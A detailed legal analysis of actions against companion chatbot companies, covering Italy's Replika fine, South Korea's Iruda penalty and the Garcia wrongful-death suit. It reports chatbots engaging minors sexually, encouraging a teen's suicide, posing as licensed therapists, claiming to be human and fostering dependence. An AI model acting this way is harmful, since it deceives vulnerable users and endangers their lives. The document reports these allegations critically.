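# Regulatory and legal actions against companion chatbot companies

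## Companion chatbots, the companies behind them and the routes open against them

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with a user across many conversations. The user may treat it as a friend, a romantic partner, a therapist or a character from a favourite story. Microsoft launched an early example, Xiaoice, in 2014, and dozens of companies now offer similar products. Since 2021, regulators, government lawyers and bereaved families in several countries have taken legal action against the companies that offer these chatbots to the public.

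For most of that period no legislature had written a law specifically for companion chatbots, so enforcers used existing laws on data protection, defective products, consumer protection, the licensing of doctors and psychologists, and online safety. California and New York passed the first US statutes on AI companions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Most actions still rely on the older laws.

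### What separates a companion from an assistant

The same language model can draft emails and write the lines of a devoted boyfriend. The product that a company builds around the model makes it a companion.

A companion chatbot has a persistent persona, with a name, a temperament and often a face and a voice. It also has memory, so a remark about a sick parent in March can come up again in May. Many companions offer role-play, in which user and chatbot keep up a shared fiction, sometimes a sexual one. Role-play gives operators a defence in court. According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

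The last difference between assistants and companions is financial. People mostly bring a task to an assistant and leave when it is done. Nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations involve practical guidance, looking for information or writing, according to a study that the retired Texas judge John Browning cites in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026). A companion has no such task to finish, and Browning argues that operators therefore depend on keeping people in conversation. He argues that they add features such as probing questions to prolong the chat, which also gives them more data for making the next version more engaging.

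That argument is broadly right but too simple for litigation. On a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat brings in no direct revenue and uses computing power that the operator pays for. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million. Both figures come from its chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Advertising changes this because each extra minute can carry another advert, but Character.AI added in-app advertising only in mid-2025. Anyone trying to prove that an operator profits from a user's compulsion needs to know how the operator earned its money at the time of the injury.

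The line between companions and assistants is also not firm, because people confide in assistants too. Plaintiffs have used the same legal theories against companies that make general assistants. Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

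### The main operators

- Character.AI is the defendant in most of the US cases. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and its users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). It stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in 2025. On 12 October 2026 it entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure under which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. A court hearing on the sale of the platform is due on 7 and 8 December, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).
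- Replika, from the US company Luka, offers each user a companion of their own. Luka says the product is for adults. Browning puts its users at more than 40 million.
- Nomi, from the US company Glimpse AI, sells customisable companions and promotes their long-term memory.
- Chai is an app with a large catalogue of chatbots. One of them, "Eliza", was the confidant of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023.
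- Iruda, from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, appeared in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student.
- Meta puts chatbot characters into its social apps, some of them with celebrities' voices, and lets users build their own in a tool called AI Studio.
- Snap offers My AI inside Snapchat, with more than 150 million users on Browning's figures. It is closer to an assistant than to a partner, but its audience is young.
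- xAI added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. California's investigation of Grok, which began in January 2026, concerns sexual images of people who had not consented to them, so it bears on companions only indirectly.

### How many people use them

User figures are hard to compare, even for a single company. In its complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) gave more than 20 million monthly active users and 180 million monthly website visitors. Browning gives more than 25 million users worldwide. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, counted more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, of which 2.1 million belong to registered minors. Accounts don't correspond one-to-one to people, and many are dormant. The number for minors is probably too low, because a child can enter an earlier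 birth year at an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth without verifying it.

The time people spend on a companion chatbot may be more useful to a court than user numbers. In The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, put average use at 80 minutes a day, close to YouTube's 84. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, cited public reporting of more than two hours a day when she testified to the US Senate in September 2025, though her testimony does not depend on the exact number.

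The best recent evidence on young people is a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) described in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social ties of some kind with AI.

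Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell which came first. But in a Stanford study of 1,006 student users of Replika, which Browning cites, 90% had experienced loneliness, and more than 63% said the companion had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. Those results are self-reported, and people the app disappointed may have stopped using it before the study.

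These surveys can't settle an individual injury claim, in which a court has to decide whether one product harmed one person. A full transcript of the conversations is far better evidence for that. The surveys matter more to regulators and legislators, who have to judge risk across a whole population. Operators will first object to them that the surveys leave the cause uncertain.

### The harms alleged

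The most serious allegation is that chatbots have encouraged self-harm and suicide, or failed to respond when a user disclosed a plan. Families have brought most of these claims, and Kentucky makes a similar one on behalf of the public. The next most serious is that chatbots have exchanged sexual content with minors. Garcia told senators that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son. According to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines permitted romantic conversations with users under 18.

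Dependence is harder to turn into a legal claim. Plaintiffs allege that a companion chatbot draws the user away from the friends and family who might have noticed that something was wrong. Dependence alone is rarely an injury that a court will compensate, so plaintiffs tend to cite it as part of the explanation for a more serious harm.

Some chatbots have also presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. This allegation is comparatively easy to prove, because whether a licence exists is a question of fact. A related allegation is that a chatbot insisted it was human, as in Browning's account of a 76-year-old man who died after falling on his way to meet a Meta character that had given him a street address.

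Finally, intimate data can be misused. People tell companions things they tell nobody else, and the operator keeps the record. In October 2024 the companion platform Muah.ai disclosed that a hacker had stolen a database of users' interactions, many of them sexually explicit. According to Hong, the assets Character.AI put up for sale included private conversations, IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users it had flagged. The company has since said that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer.

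### Who can act, and with what powers

Data protection authorities in the European Union enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or contract, for any use of personal data. An authority can start a case on a complaint or on its own initiative. It can demand documents, order the company to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It does not need to find a user who was harmed, and the company has to show that it complied. The company can challenge the decision in court. Italy's authority, the Garante, used these powers against Replika.

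State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, have been the most active enforcers in the United States. They can sue companies on behalf of residents, but many begin with a letter. In December 2025, 42 of them warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. Such letters are not binding, but an attorney general can compel answers before filing a lawsuit by issuing a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. If the answers are damaging enough, the attorney general can sue, usually under the state's unfair or deceptive practices law, and ask for an injunction and a civil penalty for each violation. Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio in August 2025. Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, and MLex reported that its claims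 rely on consumer protection and consumer data statutes, among others.

The federal counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 6(b) of its governing statute also lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Character.AI, Google, Meta, Snap and OpenAI, among others. The questions, listed by Kelley Drye, include how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm after release and protect children. The FTC can then sue or negotiate a consent order, a settlement it can enforce with penalties for years.

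Online safety regulators, such as Ofcom in Britain and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia, supervise how services manage risk and can act before anyone is injured. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner ordered the operators of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect children. Parliaments wrote these laws mainly with social networks and pornography sites in mind, so operators may argue that the laws do not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

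Prosecutors can seek prison sentences, but they have to prove a crime to the criminal standard, and most serious offences require intent. Intent is hard to prove when no person wrote the chatbot's words, so criminal cases are rare. In the clearest example, a Shanghai court in September 2025 convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit.

Private plaintiffs, who are injured users or their families, sue for damages. In the United States the operator usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the lawsuit at the start on the grounds that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents, where the plaintiff may see the operator's design papers and internal tests for the first time. The case then goes to trial or, far more often, settles.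 Private plaintiffs have the most to prove, because they must show that the product caused the injury. They are also the only enforcers who mainly seek compensation. Character.AI and Google settled several families' suits in January 2026, but a law firm representing those families had already filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out.

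| Date | Who acted | Against | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission | Scatter Lab (Iruda) | Data protection: private messages used without valid consent |
| February 2023; fine in May 2025 | Italy's Garante | Luka (Replika) | GDPR: no legal basis, poor transparency, no age verification |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia | Character Technologies, Google | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death |
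| August 2025 | Texas attorney general | Character.AI, Meta AI Studio | Investigation: privacy law, deceptive mental health services |
| August 2025 | Brazilian authorities | Meta | Child protection: sexual chatbots with childlike personas |
| September 2025 | FTC | Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and others | Compulsory questions under Section 6(b) |
| September 2025 | Shanghai prosecutors (date of conviction) | Developers of Alien Chat | Criminal law: obscene material for profit |
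| October 2025 | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Character.AI, Nomi, Chai, Chub AI | Online safety: compulsory questions on child protection |
| January 2026 | Kentucky attorney general | Character Technologies | Consumer protection and data privacy |
| 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character Technologies | Professional licensing: chatbot posing as a psychiatrist |
| October 2026 | Eight US states | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Harm to children, deception of adults |
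| November 2026 | 42 attorneys general | Character Technologies' bankruptcy sale | Privacy, consumer protection and companion chatbot laws |

### Five tests of whether an action worked

Someone deciding which route to take needs to know what happened after a case was filed, but press coverage tends to focus on the filing itself. Five tests cover most of what happened afterwards.

1. The action survived a first legal challenge. In a US lawsuit this usually means the motion to dismiss. For a regulator's order, it means the operator's first attempt to have a court suspend or annul it.
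2. It produced a binding order or a payment. Letters, pledges and investigations that end quietly do not count.
3. It changed the product, in a way that a user would notice and that the operator cannot quietly undo.
4. It stood up on appeal.
5. It left a precedent that others can use, such as a reasoned judgment or a published decision.

An action that does well on one test often does badly on another. A settlement can compensate a family and spare it a trial, but it ends the case before an appeal court can rule, which leaves later families with less precedent to cite. A regulator's fine can be carefully reasoned and still leave the chatbot largely unchanged.

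Product change is the hardest of the five to judge, because operators also change their products in response to bad press and rising costs, and seldom give the real reason. Companies can also undo a change that no order requires. Character.AI restricted minors' chats voluntarily, and a coalition of 40 states has objected that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

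## Using data protection law: Replika in Italy and Iruda in South Korea

Data protection law readily applies to companion chatbots because operators that keep months of intimate conversation hold a great deal of personal data. In the two most developed cases, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission penalised Scatter Lab over Iruda in 2021, and Italy's Garante fined Luka €5 million over Replika in 2025.

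### The duties that operators most often breach

Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal basis for each separate use of personal data. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the user, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the operator's own legitimate interests. Generating a reply to a message, storing the message so that the chatbot can mention it months later, and training a model on it are three separate uses. A contract can usually justify the reply, since the user signed up to get one. It justifies training much less easily, because the chatbot could reply without training on the conversation. An operator that relies on legitimate interests instead has to name a genuine interest and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that the user's rights do not outweigh that interest.

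The operator must choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data. Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR require it to tell users, in language they can understand, which basis it relies on for each purpose, how long it keeps the data and whether the data leaves Europe.

Children need specific protection, and Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR require operators to build safeguards into the product from the start. Minors in Italy also generally lack the legal capacity to make a binding contract, so an operator whose legal basis is its contract with the user may have no basis for processing a 14-year-old's messages.

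Article 9, the strictest rule, forbids any use of data about health, sex life and sexual orientation unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. People routinely tell companions about their depression and their sexual fantasies, so a regulator would seem to have its best case here. In Italy, the Garante initially raised Article 9 but then dropped it.

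The company's burden of proving that it complied with these duties decided much of the Italian case.

### The order that blocked Replika

The Garante began investigating Replika on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks of the app. Its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), gives the full history of the case.

On 2 February 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an urgent power to order Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Minors could receive sexually explicit replies, and nothing stopped the conversation even when users made clear they were under age. The Garante also found that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing minors' data.

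The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, did not need a court's permission to order Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order in practice required Luka to shut down the service in Italy. Luka blocked its app and website there.

Luka asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April. After a hearing on 31 May it offered to end sexual conversations for Italian users. It proposed a free version of the app and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that the payment card would serve as a further check on age. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

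1. show every user in Italy an updated privacy policy before registration and before access;
2. put an age gate on all registration pages;
3. add a cooling-off period, so that a minor who had been refused could not immediately enter a different date of birth;
4. give users in Italy a simple way to exercise their data rights, including objection, access, correction and deletion;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis that would block them later on;
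6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate content, so that the chatbot would not repeat it.

Luka had to meet the first four conditions by 28 July 2023 and submit both plans 15 days before it reopened the service in Italy. On 14 July it told the Garante that it had met all six conditions.

The second condition was weak from the start, because a child can get past an age gate by entering a false date of birth. A cooling-off period adds little, since it hinders only children who enter their real date of birth the first time. The Garante did not ask for age verification, meaning a check against evidence such as an identity document, although it later used that term for what Luka had built.

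Even so, the urgent order changed the product faster than anything that followed. The Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023 had a similar effect. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### What Luka argued

Luka mainly argued that Replika is for adults, citing its terms of service, its age rating of 17 and over in Apple's App Store (the highest Apple allowed), and the paywall on adult content. The company also said that its mobile app had an age gate before the order. The Garante concluded that Replika had no age check, either at registration or during use, before 2 February 2023.

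Luka cited its contract with the user as the legal basis for "Chatbot Interaction" (the conversation itself) and its legitimate interests as the basis for "Model Development" (improving the language model). For model development, it used users' reactions to replies (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of whole conversations, and "snippets", short extracts that gave the reactions some context. Luka said that it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets at random, so that it used no personal data for training.

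On health and sex life, Luka argued more boldly that users give explicit consent under Article 9 by sharing such details spontaneously. This argument is poor because explicit consent means an express statement agreeing to a particular use, made after the company has explained that use. Somebody who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage has made no such statement.

Luka also disputed the Garante's authority, saying that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible for the case.

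Luka stopped answering the Garante after it was sent a formal notice of the alleged infringements on 27 February 2024, and it did not ask for a hearing. The Garante noted the lack of a reply under each of the three headings of its decision. Because the company carries the burden of proof, ignoring the notice leaves the regulator to decide on whatever documents it already has.

### What the Garante decided in 2025

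The Garante assessed Luka's conduct as it stood on 2 February 2023, the date of its urgent order, and found three groups of breaches.

Luka had not identified its legal bases (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6). In its July 2022 privacy policy, Luka said only that it processed data where the service required it, where the user had consented or where the law otherwise authorised it. The policy did not link these grounds to particular uses or mention any basis for training. Luka's impact assessment did separate conversation from training, but it was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen its legal bases before February 2023. It also named legitimate interests as the basis for training without working through the three-part test. A dated and reasoned assessment would have made this finding much harder to reach.

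Luka had also broken the transparency rules (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13). Its privacy policy existed only in English and gave no storage periods. It warned under-13s not to use the service but didn't say that everyone under 18 was excluded. Parts of it were misleading even by Luka's own account. For example, it said that users consented to the transfer of their data to the United States, while Luka told the Garante that no transfer in the legal sense took place.

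The third finding concerns age. The Garante had accused Luka of lacking a valid legal basis and valid consent for processing children's data under Articles 6, 7 and 8. It withdrew that accusation because Luka did not offer the service to minors and so had no duty to find a legal basis for processing that was not supposed to happen. It relied instead on data minimisation, the principle that a company may collect only the data it needs. A service for adults needs no data about children, so the messages Luka collected from children were unnecessary, and it collected them because it had no age check (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)). This argument is useful to enforcers because they can use an operator's "adults only" defence as part of the case against it.

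The decision also records what had changed by April 2025. Luka had repaired the legal-basis problem with a new privacy policy in February 2024. The policy was still only in English, though, and still vague on storage periods. The age gate had flaws that a teenager could find in an afternoon:

- A user could change the date of birth in the profile after registering, and Luka did not check the change. A child who had lied to get in could enter their real age and carry on.
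- The 24-hour cooling-off period failed in a browser's private mode, where a user could simply register with another email address, even one that did not exist.
- The app asked users to confirm their age only if they said unambiguously that they were under 18. It did not react to other clear signs.

The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the policy and the age checks, and 60 days to report what it had done. The Garante did not renew the block. The operative part of the decision contains only a declaration of unlawfulness, orders to comply and the fine, although the IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes the outcome as a reaffirmed ban.

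### The size of the fine

The Garante has not published a breakdown of the €5 million by infringement, and it withholds the penalty section of its decision while an appeal is pending. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, *AI*, gives a single total for all the infringements. The Garante may not have set a separate amount for each one. Where several breaches arise from linked processing, the GDPR limits the total fine to the maximum for the most serious breach. The Garante has set other fines this way, as Giustizia Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* explains in discussing a fine of €2.6 million.

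The fine is a quarter of the fixed €20 million ceiling. The alternative ceiling of 4% of worldwide turnover would apply only if Luka's turnover exceeded €500 million a year. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks the fine 16th of 543 in Italy and 74th of 3,051 overall. According to the database, Luka could have settled under Italian law by paying half the amount within 60 days, but it appealed instead.

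The Garante found that the missing age check breached both Article 25, the duty to build data protection into a product's design, and the Article 5 principle of data minimisation. The second finding raised the maximum fine for the design failure, because a breach of Article 25 alone is capped at €10 million or 2% of turnover, while a breach of an Article 5 principle has a higher cap.

2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a blog post by a compliance vendor, lists three aggravating factors behind the decision: systematic disregard of basic requirements, the large number of people affected, including minors, and the risk from Replika's international reach. Readers cannot check this list against the published decision, which is missing the relevant passages.

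### Could Luka's appeal succeed?

Luka's appeal against the decision appears to be undecided. The Garante's pages on the case still carry a note that it is pending. The Replika decision also remains online, whereas the Garante replaced its decision against OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), with a notice explaining the removal after it lost that case.

The OpenAI case shows that a court can annul such a fine without deciding whether the company broke the law. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT for failings that included a missing legal basis for training, poor transparency and no age verification. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the entire decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the other nine.

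That ground concerned the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company processes data across EU borders, the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead and is the company's sole point of contact. If a company has no EU establishment, every national authority can act against it. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings and almost nine months before the fine.

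The GDPR does not say which authority handles a case when a company gains an EU establishment partway through, so the court turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has taken its final decision. The Garante argued that this rule covers only continuing infringements and that OpenAI's had ended before February 2024. The court rejected the distinction because the EDPB had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which does not exclude others. The judge added that a court should not have to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority may hear it.

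*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, concludes that the procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is fair for Italy, but the Irish authority can still legally pursue the same conduct. However, only 0.6% of the fines Ireland had issued against major companies had been collected, according to the privacy group noyb (PPC Land, 2026).

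Luka's position looks similar at first sight, but the facts differ where it counts.

| | OpenAI | Luka |
|---|---|---|
| EU establishment | Irish subsidiary, incorporated March 2023 | Unnamed Dutch presence, asserted in May 2023 |
| Recognition by the lead authority | Ireland, 15 February 2024 | None shown to the Garante |
| Notice of infringement | 26 January 2024 | 27 February 2024 |
| Reply to the notice | Written defence and a hearing | None |
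| Final decision | 2 November 2024, €15 million | 10 April 2025, €5 million |
| Court | Annulled, 18 March 2026 | Appeal pending |

Luka told the Garante that it had employees in the Netherlands, some of whom made decisions about data and the development of its models, but it did not name a Dutch company or supply a registration document. Its privacy policy and terms of service mentioned no Dutch office, and the terms described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Garante officials noted that without a company name they could not ask the Dutch authority to check. They therefore treated Luka as a company with no EU establishment and took jurisdiction because it offered Replika to people in Italy. As proof of this, they cited Luka's letter saying that it had cut off access from Italy.

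On the current record, the OpenAI judgment does not help Luka. The court held that authority passed to Ireland when Ireland formally recognised a real subsidiary, and it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case before then. Luka only asserted in 2023 that it had a Dutch establishment, and it would have to prove this. If it could, its argument would be stronger than OpenAI's, because the establishment would have existed before the Garante sent its notice. A stable office with real activity counts as an establishment under the GDPR even if it is not a subsidiary, but a lead authority must also find that the office takes the decisions about personal data. An Italian court hearing this kind of appeal can consider the facts afresh, so employment contracts and a lease from Amsterdam could still change the outcome.

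One passage near the end of the Tribunale di Roma judgment could help Luka even without a Dutch office. The judge read two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, as allowing the Garante to penalise only operators with a company or stable organisation in Italy. Luka has neither, as far as the decision shows. Taken literally, the passage would stop the Garante from penalising any foreign operator without an Italian office. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(2) of the GDPR, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, or with the judge's own view that the case against OpenAI had begun lawfully. The passage is better read as applying only where another country's authority has the lead, but Luka's lawyers will probably still quote it.

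Luka may have a better argument about time than about the Netherlands. In January 2026 the Court of Cassation held that a 120-day limit on the Garante's penalty phase is mandatory. Days later the Court of Rome took the same approach to the authority's deadlines in a case brought by the broadcaster Rai, although it annulled Rai's fine mainly on the merits. According to the law firm Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026), the 120 days start when the authority notifies the company of its preliminary findings. The Garante notified Luka on 27 February 2024 and issued its decision 408 days later. How the limit applies to the Replika proceedings is unsettled, and Luka may be unable to use the argument if its original appeal did not raise it.

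Courts can also strike down a fine because of how the regulator set it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon in March 2026 because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had breached the GDPR.

Under Article 66 of the GDPR, any national authority may take urgent temporary measures, for up to three months, to protect people in its own country, wherever the operator is established. An authority could therefore still block a companion chatbot, as the Garante did in February 2023, even if only the lead authority could later fine the operator.

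### Can an operator train on intimate conversations?

The Replika decision leaves this question open. The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for training by February 2023, but it did not decide whether legitimate interests, the basis Luka named afterwards, could suffice. It reserved that issue for a separate inquiry covering the model's whole life cycle. According to the Garante's press release announcing the fine, *AI* (2025), the authority asked Luka about its risk assessments, its protection of data during development and training, the types of data it used, and whether it anonymised or pseudonymised them. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), lists "relational" AI among the authority's most significant areas of intervention.

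Luka's argument that it trains only on de-identified data has two weaknesses. The chats are personal data until Luka de-identifies them, and de-identifying them is itself a use that needs a legal basis. Removing names also may not be enough, because an extract in which somebody describes an affair with a colleague at a small school can identify both people without naming them.

Legitimate interests may also fail on the balancing test. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests where a company processes data on a large scale in ways users cannot reasonably expect, especially if the user is a child. That case was about a social network, and companion conversations are more intimate. Legitimate interests also do not satisfy Article 9, so training on messages about health or sex would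 still need one of that article's own exceptions. The urgent order of February 2023 cited Article 9, but the notice of infringement a year later did not. The Garante never ruled on Luka's theory that sharing amounts to consent.

South Korea's regulator did rule on the use of intimate messages for training. Before releasing Iruda, Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, to find out what the messages revealed about a relationship. Scatter Lab then used about 9.4 billion of those messages, from about 600,000 users, to develop and run Iruda.

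Scatter Lab trained the model on the full collection of messages. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda selected its replies, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a real woman had typed to her boyfriend. The company had not removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the messages before training. After users complained that personal details were appearing in Iruda's replies, and amid a separate outcry over its remarks about minorities, the company withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, about three weeks after launch.

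Scatter Lab argued that users had consented, because the two apps' privacy policies listed developing new services as a purpose and it treated logging in as agreement. In April 2021 the Commission rejected this argument, reasoning that people who submit their chats for relationship advice would not expect them to be used in a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had broken the law by processing information about users' sex lives without separate consent, collecting data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's permission, and publishing some of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The total penalty was 103.3 million won (then about $93,000), or roughly 170 won for each user whose conversations it used.

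The Commission's reasoning would apply fairly well in Europe, since the GDPR also ties a company to the purpose for which it collected the data, but it would not settle the Replika inquiry. Scatter Lab moved messages from one product to a completely different one, while Luka trained Replika on conversations with Replika, which users might half expect. Luka also says it removed identifiers, which Scatter Lab did not do. But both cases involve people who never used the product and whom the user's consent does not cover. Every KakaoTalk conversation had a second participant who had accepted no privacy policy, and Replika's users talk about their partners, parents and friends. The same problem arises when an operator sells its chat records, and Hong reported that private conversations were among the assets Character.AI put up for sale in its bankruptcy.

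The Commission's penalty went to the state, and some of the people affected sued Scatter Lab for compensation. In June 2025, more than four years after Iruda's withdrawal, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded 100,000 won (about $70) to plaintiffs whose ordinary personal data the company had misused, 300,000 won to those whose sensitive data it had misused, and 400,000 won to those in both groups.

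These are small sums for private messages, and would barely cover one person's legal fees. If all 600,000 affected users could claim, they would be owed 60 billion won at the lowest rate, about 580 times the Commission's penalty. Only people who sued received anything, so Scatter Lab paid a tiny fraction of that.

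## Suing for injury: product liability and negligence after Garcia v. Character Technologies

The plaintiffs in Seoul only had to prove that Scatter Lab had misused their data. A family that blames a chatbot for a child's death asks for far more money and has to prove that the product caused the death. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled on the motions to dismiss and let nearly all of the case proceed. The parties settled before trial, so that ruling is the main guidance from the case.

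### What a plaintiff has to prove

Plaintiffs usually plead product liability and negligence together. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for injuries caused by its defective product, even if the maker was careful. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed the user a duty of care and breached it. Under either theory, the plaintiff must also prove that the defect or breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

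Unlike negligence, strict liability requires a product. Courts built the doctrine around things like cars, water heaters and chairs, and chatbot companies argue that a chatbot is a service that supplies words. A plaintiff who loses that argument can still win on negligence, which is a good reason to plead both.

Proving a defect is harder, and the test varies by state. Florida courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California courts accept that test, but a plaintiff there can instead show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so one harmful reply doesn't prove that the design was defective. The plaintiff has to identify a decision the company made, such as leaving out a crisis response, and show that the decision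 made harmful replies likely.

A failure-to-warn claim needs less engineering evidence. The plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, and that a warning would have changed what happened.

Damage is rarely in dispute after a death. In the suicide cases, causation is the hardest element.

### What Garcia alleged

The facts here come mainly from the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true in that order, and no jury ever tested them.

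Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to a character posing as a teacher and another posing as a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to her and not to encourage other women's interest.

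Within a couple of months he was withdrawing to his bedroom, and he left the school basketball team. He began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. His schoolwork got worse, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

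On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. He tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer, according to The Dispatch, and found the phone five days later in her jewellery box. He told the Daenerys character he would come home to her and asked what she would say if he could do so right then. The character replied "please do my sweet king". Moments later he shot himself with his stepfather's pistol.

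Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google and its parent, Alphabet. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe the case, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

### The ruling, claim by claim

In a ruling signed on 20 May 2025, Conway permanently dismissed one claim and let the rest go ahead. Garcia dropped Alphabet as a defendant.

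| Claim | Main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Character.AI is a service, not a product | Proceeds, so far as it concerns defects in the app |
| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege that she monitored Sewell's technology use or read warnings | Proceeds: no authority requires a plaintiff to plead that |
| Negligence | The defendants owed Sewell no duty | Proceeds: they created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
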